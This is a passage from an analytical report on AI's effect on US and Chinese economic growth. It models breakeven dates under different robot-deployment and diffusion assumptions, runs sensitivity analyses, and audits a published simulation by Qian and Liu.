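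The United States could still start first. If American AGI arrives six months earlier and is used immediately in robot factories, a one-year doubling time gives the United States 41 percent more output than it would have without the head start. Binder's example of a runaway Chinese lead requires the United States to give up the technology while China adopts it. The model also assumes a planner who directs investment wherever it adds most to growth, and neither country has one. The case for China is therefore that its transition would be shorter, which is plausible, rather than that its robots would multiply faster indefinitely.

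### Copying and catch-up growth

Some historical evidence suggests that leads fade. Sytsma cites Britain's early monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, which rivals eroded. In January 2025, DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models with far less compute. But a country that copies a model still needs data centres to run it and firms that know how to use it.

The delay before new technologies reach poorer countries has also shrunk over time. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) cites Comin and Mestieri's research on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about six years later than rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years later. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it has widened.

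Even reliable copying can leave a follower further behind for a long time. Latham-Proença assumes that AI raises growth in the leading countries over 15 years and that followers get exactly the same boost after a fixed lag. The income gap that the lag creates is:

income without the lag ÷ income with it = e^(boost to growth × lag in years)

With a boost of 16 percentage points, income is almost five times as high without a ten-year lag as with one. The gap widens until the follower has received the full boost, 25 years after the start, and nothing in the model closes it afterwards. In Davidson's example, a constant delay also produced a growing ratio.

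The followers in this calculation are low- and middle-income countries other than China, but the formula applies to any lag. With the same boost, China's income would be about 8 percent lower with a half-year lag than with no lag, 27 percent lower with a two-year lag, and 55 percent lower with a five-year lag.

Latham-Proença also estimates the lag from costs, multiplying the time machine costs take to halve by the number of halvings needed to offset the follower's cost disadvantage. If machine costs halve every three years and Chinese wages are a fifth of American ones, Chinese firms automate about seven years later. If robots also cost a third as much in China, the lag is only 2.2 years. It could be shorter still, because low-paid workers often produce less per hour, so the gap in labour costs per unit of output is smaller than the gap in wages.

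Coefficient Giving describes two ways the gap could close after the transition. The boost to growth could fade, with followers still getting the last of it after the leaders had slowed down. Or followers could grow faster than leaders, which requires growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy rather than from expensive machines. The price of machines is a serious obstacle for a poor country, but China makes many of its own, so it has a better chance of catching up this way.

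Imam and Temple (2026) argue in the IMF paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that AI helps countries catch up only to the extent that it makes learning, adapting and implementing technology cheaper where those abilities are weakest. Cheap AI models may therefore do little for a country whose firms cannot use them productively. This should be less of a problem for China than for most other countries that are behind, because of its engineers and robot makers.

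The speed of copying may matter more than access. If the leader's AI designed products a hundred times as fast as people do, a product might become obsolete while human engineers were still taking it apart. Davidson replies that followers would have their own AI, which would speed up copying too. This is more convincing for a country whose models are half a year behind than for one that has none, but AI could improve a great deal in half a year during an intelligence explosion.

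Diffusion also has a limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower, six months behind the leader, that advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion stops if the follower takes the lead, since it has nothing left to copy. Copying American AI could therefore shrink the American edge to what comes from having more cognitive work to automate, but China would still need faster growth in physical work to gain more than the United States.

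### When the breakeven never comes

The two-country example can include these effects with one extra term. Suppose the accumulated American lead adds a fixed fraction of itself to the American edge each year, or loses a fraction through copying. The breakeven dates, in years after AI arrives, are then:

| Effect of the accumulated lead | Growth breakeven, rapid path | Level breakeven, rapid path | Growth breakeven, gradual path | Level breakeven, gradual path |
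|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying removes 14 percent of it a year | 2.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 16.4 |
| None (baseline) | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Feeds itself at 5 percent a year | 3.0 | 5.8 | 16.2 | 29.0 |
| Feeds itself at 10 percent a year | 3.3 | 6.2 | never | never |
| Feeds itself at 40 percent a year | never | never | never | never |

Breakeven never comes if feedback from the American lead adds more to the US growth edge than robots in China remove, because the edge then widens from the start and never stops widening. When AI arrives, the United States gains 2.5 points a year on China. Feedback of 10 percent adds 0.25 points to that edge over the first year. Robots in China reduce it by 0.9 points a year on the rapid path but by only 0.225 on the gradual one. The feedback threshold above which breakeven never comes is therefore one divided by the number of years to the growth breakeven without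 feedback, which gives 36 percent on the rapid path and 9 percent on the gradual one. With a robot ramp of 0.01, which would suit a successful humanoid boom, it is 18 percent.

Sytsma uses the table's 10 percent feedback to illustrate an intelligence explosion, and the simulations go up to 50 percent. A fairly mild explosion would therefore prevent a Chinese breakeven on the gradual path, but it would take a strong one to prevent it on the rapid path.

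For the breakeven never to come, the feedback also has to extend to physical work. If AI only improves software and the elasticity between cognitive and physical work is around 0.5, the American gain is capped at about 2.3 times output, and the feedback fades as output nears that limit. American AI would also have to make American robots better or cheaper, and the United States would have to keep those advances from Chinese factories. The effect would be similar if Chinese firms took a long time to adopt robots, as in the simulation by Benzell and colleagues, where China's accumulated gain stays below America's until at least 2100.

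An early American lead is temporary if robots spread quickly, or if Chinese firms can use or copy American AI within a year or two. Robots that build robots would help China most if its factories got through the slow first doubling sooner. Blocking diffusion matters more on the gradual path, where copying at 14 percent a year brings the growth breakeven forward by more than four years, against about five months on the rapid path.

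The same feedback works for China after the level breakeven. If a lead reinforces itself at 5 percent a year, a Chinese lead would too, on top of an already growing advantage in robots. On the gradual path, the United States would have about 29 years to prevent China from taking the lead, and regaining it afterwards would be much harder.

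## Testing an estimate and finding its errors

With the baseline inputs of the two-country example, AI starts to add more to Chinese growth than to American growth 2.8 years after it arrives if robots are deployed rapidly, and 11.1 years after if they are deployed gradually. Most of those inputs are guesses. An analyst can change them and recalculate the date to see which guesses matter and how wide the estimate's range should be.

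### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and leaves the rest at their baseline values. The table gives the growth breakeven in years after AI's arrival. The level breakeven takes exactly twice as long in every row except the one for elasticity.

| Input changed | Baseline value | New value | Rapid path | Gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| Growth of robot work in China, relative to the US | 2 times | Equal | 8.3 | 33.3 |
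| Growth of robot work in China, relative to the US | 2 times | 1.5 times | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Growth of robot work in China, relative to the US | 2 times | 3 times | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Growth of Chinese cognitive work | 8 percent a year | 10 percent | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Growth of Chinese cognitive work | 8 percent a year | 5 percent | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Growth of American cognitive work | 10 percent a year | 8 percent | 1.8 | 7.1 |
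| Growth of American cognitive work | 10 percent a year | 12 percent | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| American cognitive and physical shares | 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Elasticity between cognitive and physical work | 1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Capital | No-AI path | Grows with output | 2.3 | 9.2 |

The two assumptions about robots affect the wait until breakeven most. Cutting China's robot growth from three times the American rate to the same rate makes the wait five times as long, and moving from the rapid path to the gradual one makes it four times as long. Growth in cognitive work has the next largest effect and can roughly double the wait. The shares, the elasticity and the treatment of capital each change it by about a fifth or less. On the rapid path, an adoption rule that made Chinese firms wait eighteen years before deploying robots would have a larger effect than anything in the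 table.

There is also a breakeven date only if the robot ratio is above one half. Physical work's share is twice as large in China as in the United States, so if Chinese robot work grew only half as fast as American robot work, robots would add equally to growth in both countries and China would never make up the American edge in cognitive work.

The ranking changes if each input is changed by the same percentage. Raising American cognitive growth by a tenth, from 10 to 11 percent a year, delays the breakeven by 18 percent, while raising the robot ratio by a tenth, from 2 to 2.2, brings it forward by only 12 percent. American cognitive growth has the larger effect because the American edge of 2.5 points is the difference between 4.5 and 2, so a 10 percent rise in the 4.5 increases the edge by 18 percent.

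Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, describe two standard charts. A tornado diagram varies each input across its own plausible range, while a spider diagram varies each by the same percentages, which they consider rarely realistic. The tornado diagram suits the breakeven date better because nobody knows the robot ratio to within 10%.

### Changing several inputs together

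Two changes at once can do more than the sum of their separate effects. On the gradual path, equal robot growth adds 22.2 years to the wait, and Chinese cognitive growth of 5 percent adds 3.3. Added to the baseline, these give 36.7 years, but the true figure with both changes is 43.3:

| Robot work in China, relative to the US | Chinese cognitive work grows 5 percent | 8 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
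| Equal | 43.3 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 1.5 times | 21.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 2 times | 14.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| 3 times | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The extra years come from the form of the calculation, which divides one uncertain quantity by another:

years to growth breakeven = (0.45 × growth of US cognitive work − 0.25 × growth of Chinese cognitive work) ÷ (k × (0.30 × robot ratio − 0.15))

Growth rates here are in percent a year, and k is in percentage points, so k is 2 on the rapid path and 0.5 on the gradual one.

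The size of an effect depends on the starting values used in the test. Raising the robot ratio by a tenth shortens the wait until breakeven by 17 percent if the ratio is 1, but by 11 percent if it is 3. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) calls a test around one set of inputs local and one across their whole range global.

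Researchers often use local tests on models they do not suit. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third changed one input at a time, although few of the models were clearly linear. They calculate that with ten inputs this method leaves more than 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored. Kozlova and Yeomans found the same method in two-thirds of 131 papers on the value of flexibility in investment, and a global method in only four.

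When three inputs are uncertain, an analyst can calculate the growth breakeven date for every combination of values. Taking k at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, the robot ratio at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and Chinese cognitive growth at 5, 8 and 10 percent gives 36 dates. They range from 1.3 to 43.3 years after AI arrives, with a median of about 7 years. The middle half fall between about 4 and 13 years.

Those figures weight every combination equally, which gives the rapid path more weight than it deserves. If the gradual path gets three times the weight of the rapid path, and the middle value of k gets twice the weight of the other values, the median rises to about 9 years and the middle half of the estimates runs from 5 to 17 years.

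Saltelli and colleagues call this step uncertainty analysis. Sensitivity analysis then divides the uncertainty in the result among the inputs. In the 36 equally weighted cases, the robot ratio accounts for 49 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the wait, k for 45 percent and Chinese cognitive growth for 6 percent. Better data on robots would therefore narrow the range, while better data on Chinese office software would hardly change it.

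Another method, which Kozlova and Yeomans describe as Monte Carlo filtering, suits a yes-or-no question such as whether the breakeven comes within ten years. The analyst sorts the simulated cases by outcome and looks for inputs that differ between the groups. Here the breakeven takes longer than ten years in 13 of the 36 cases. This happens in seven of the nine cases with equal robot growth and in none of the nine in which Chinese robot work grows three times as fast. It also happens in eight of the twelve cases on the gradual path and in only one of the twelve on the rapid path.

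With more inputs, there are soon too many combinations to list, so analysts draw random values instead, as Sytsma did in RAND's simulations. Such runs can also show which inputs have little effect on the result. Cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the proportion of Sytsma's runs that ended in a decisive advantage by less than one percentage point.

Inputs that depend on each other should vary together. AI that speeds up office work would probably also speed up robot design. Suppose cognitive work grows 20 percent faster or slower than the baseline in both countries, and robot deployment is either rapid or gradual. If the two are unrelated, the breakeven falls between 2.2 and 13.3 years. If faster cognitive growth always comes with rapid deployment and slower growth with gradual deployment, the breakeven falls between 3.3 and 8.9 years, so ignoring the link makes the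 estimate look less certain than it is.

Input ranges that are too narrow cause the opposite mistake, making the estimate look more certain than it is. Dropping the case of equal robot growth cuts the longest wait from 43 years to 22. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust their ranges because ranges that reflect the real uncertainty can give an inconveniently wide answer. Readers should therefore ask why each range stops where it does.

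### Auditing a published simulation

Yuxinyue Qian and Jun Liu, of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, published *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* in October 2025. It suits an audit because it compares China and the United States directly and lists its inputs. Qian and Liu simulate 20 years with five models:

| Model | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Chinese output is 57 percent of American output |
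| 2 | Helps people work | AI raises output slightly more in the United States |
| 3 | Helps people, and AI agents gain from being connected | Connections add up to 0.9 percent in the United States and 0.4 percent in China |
| 4 | Produces on its own | American output stays higher, but Chinese output grows faster |
| 5 | Produces on its own, with connected agents | Connections add up to 0.4 percent in the United States and 0.3 percent in China |

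They conclude that the United States leads while AI assists people, and that China could narrow the gap or even overtake once AI produces independently. The second half of that conclusion rests on the fourth model:

Y = h × Nᵇ × ((1 − w) × R)¹⁻ᵇ + m × Gᵇ × (w × R × (1 + 0.2 × s))¹⁻ᵇ

Output (Y) is what people produce plus what AI produces. There are N workers and G AI agents. They share the capital stock R, of which AI uses a fraction w. The exponent b is labour's share of income, about 0.59 in both countries, and s measures AI's progress from 0 to 1. The efficiency of people is h, and the efficiency of AI is m. The inputs that matter most are:

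| Input | China | United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents at the start | 149.5 million | 44.5 million | People who use generative AI |
| Agents added each year | 5 million | 1.5 million | Reports of new Chinese agents, with the same relative growth in the US |
| Share of capital given to AI | 5 percent | 15 percent | Surveys of how widely and deeply firms use AI |
| Efficiency of people (h) | 90 | 532 | GDP in 2010 |
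| Efficiency of AI (m) | 483 | 688 | GDP in 2019 that people's efficiency does not explain |

The last row contains the weakest step. Qian and Liu work out how efficient people were in 2010 and assume that this never improves. Under that assumption, Chinese workers using 90 percent of the 2019 capital stock would have produced about $8.6 trillion that year. Actual GDP was $14.6 trillion, and they attribute the remaining $5.9 trillion to an assumed 100 million AI agents. In the model, AI therefore produced about 41 percent of China's GDP and about 30 percent of America's three years before ChatGPT was released. The GDP figures are not adjusted for inflation, so rising prices also count as AI output.

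China's productivity grew faster than America's in the 2010s, so this method makes AI look unusually productive in China. With the same amount of capital, an AI agent produces 5.4 times as much as a worker in China, but only 1.3 times as much in the United States. Moving a tenth of China's capital from people to AI raises Chinese output by 19 percent immediately. The result that China gains when AI produces on its own follows largely from this method.

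The share of capital given to AI then determines how close China gets. Qian and Liu's baseline gives AI 5 percent of Chinese capital and 15 percent of American capital, but their comparison of the two countries' output uses 15 percent for both. Recalculating the fourth model from the published inputs shows the difference:

| Assumption | Chinese output relative to American, at the start | After 20 years |
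|---|---|---|
| AI gets 5 percent of capital in China and 15 percent in the US | 73 percent | 78 percent |
| AI gets 15 percent in both | 87 percent | 97 percent |
| 5 and 15 percent, and Chinese AI becomes as efficient as American AI | 73 percent | 93 percent |
| 15 percent in both, and Chinese AI becomes as efficient as American AI | 87 percent | 121 percent |

China overtakes within 20 years only in the last row. With 15 percent in both countries and no change in efficiency, China overtakes after about 30 years, a decade after the simulation ends.

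Qian and Liu justify the rise in Chinese efficiency with test scores, on which Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones by the end of 2024. But these scores measure only what a model can do, while m also includes everything else that made an economy more productive in the 2010s. Qian and Liu also hold American efficiency at 688 for all 20 years.

The model's count of agents has a similar problem, because it treats each person who uses generative AI for work as one agent, so a country with more people automatically has more AI. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China. If the number of agents depended on computing power instead, China would start with 2.8 million agents, and its output would start at about 48 percent of America's rather than 87 percent, even with 15 percent of its capital given to AI. China's efficient models could run more agents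 on each chip, so the right number is probably between the two counts.

Qian and Liu argue that Chinese agents will multiply faster, using factory robots as a stand-in because there is no standard count of software agents. They fit a curve to each country's yearly robot installations from 2014 to 2023, and China's accelerates while America's slows. They therefore assume that China's yearly addition of agents rises by 20 percent over the simulation. Factory robot installations are poor evidence about the growth of office software. The American curve also has installations falling in 2025, when they actually rose by 12 percent, and reaching zero around 2039. However, the assumption has little effect on the results, adding between one and four percentage points to China's relative output after 20 years.

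The American lead in the second model is just as fragile. After 20 years, AI raises output by 23.6 percent in the United States and 23.4 percent in China. The model uses the same assumptions for both countries about how much AI helps people, and the early difference comes mostly from its start dates for the take-off, which are the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the United States and of DeepSeek, two years later, for China.

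The simulation therefore gives no usable breakeven date, though its more general point is sound. If AI can produce without people, a country that multiplies AI producers quickly can make up for a weaker start. But the model does not separate software from robots, so it cannot show which country would multiply them faster.

### Common errors

Growth and level breakeven dates are easy to confuse because both describe China pulling ahead. The Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy, expects China's economy to grow almost twice as fast as America's between 2026 and 2040 but still be about $5 trillion smaller at the end, according to the Ukrainian news site UNIAN. Qian and Liu's fourth model can cause the same confusion, because China's curve can be steeper than America's while still below it. In the two-country example, mistaking the growth breakeven for the level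 breakeven on the gradual path would give a date eleven years too early.

Counting factory robots as general workers also makes the estimated breakeven earlier. Using China's fivefold lead in installed industrial robots as the ratio of robot growth would move the growth breakeven on the gradual path from 11.1 years to 3.7. But that lead covers only factory machines, while the ratio is meant to cover all physical work.

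Failing to subtract the growth that would happen without AI overstates what AI adds, especially in China. Suppose China would grow by 4 percent a year without AI and the United States by 2 percent. An analyst who compares total growth rates will find China ahead after 0.6 years under rapid robot deployment and 2.2 years under gradual deployment.

Taking the no-AI path from a different source can cause the opposite error. Epoch AI's GATE model leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, so subtracting a forecast of ordinary growth from its results would remove growth they never included. The matching baseline is a run of the same model without automation. Qian and Liu use their own baseline, but their earlier *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) fixes both population and resources, so output without AI never grows.

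An estimate that assumes policy won't change is least reliable on the gradual path, where governments have time to react. Suppose that, five years after AI arrives, an American programme makes robot work accelerate as fast in the United States as in China. The growth breakeven then moves from 11.1 years to 14.2. On the rapid path, the same programme would come too late because the breakeven would already have passed. Export controls can work quickly, but Washington can also reverse them quickly. An analyst can account for policy changes by running the estimate with and without each likely policy.

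Forecasts of when China will become the largest economy can shift by years. Cebr brought its date forward by five years to 2028, according to the World Economic Forum's *China to leapfrog U.S. as world's biggest economy by 2028* (2021), and two years later pushed it back to 2036. In *We forecast that China will be the world's largest economy for only 21 years* (2023), Cebr also expected the United States to regain first place in 2057, a reversal that a single overtaking date leaves out.

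Wells Fargo postponed the date when it expected China's economy to overtake America's from 2032 to 2042, according to FXStreet's *China's rise to the world's largest economy is delayed* (2024). In February 2026 it moved the date to 2049, according to Action Forex's *China's Ascension to Top Economy Delayed… Again* (2026). The same analysis gives 2038 if the yuan rises as currency markets expect. If the IMF's forecasts continue and the exchange rate holds steady, China never overtakes. These dates concern the size of the two economies rather than their gains from AI, but a range from 2038 to never, with the exchange rate named as the main reason for its width, would have been more useful than 2049 alone.
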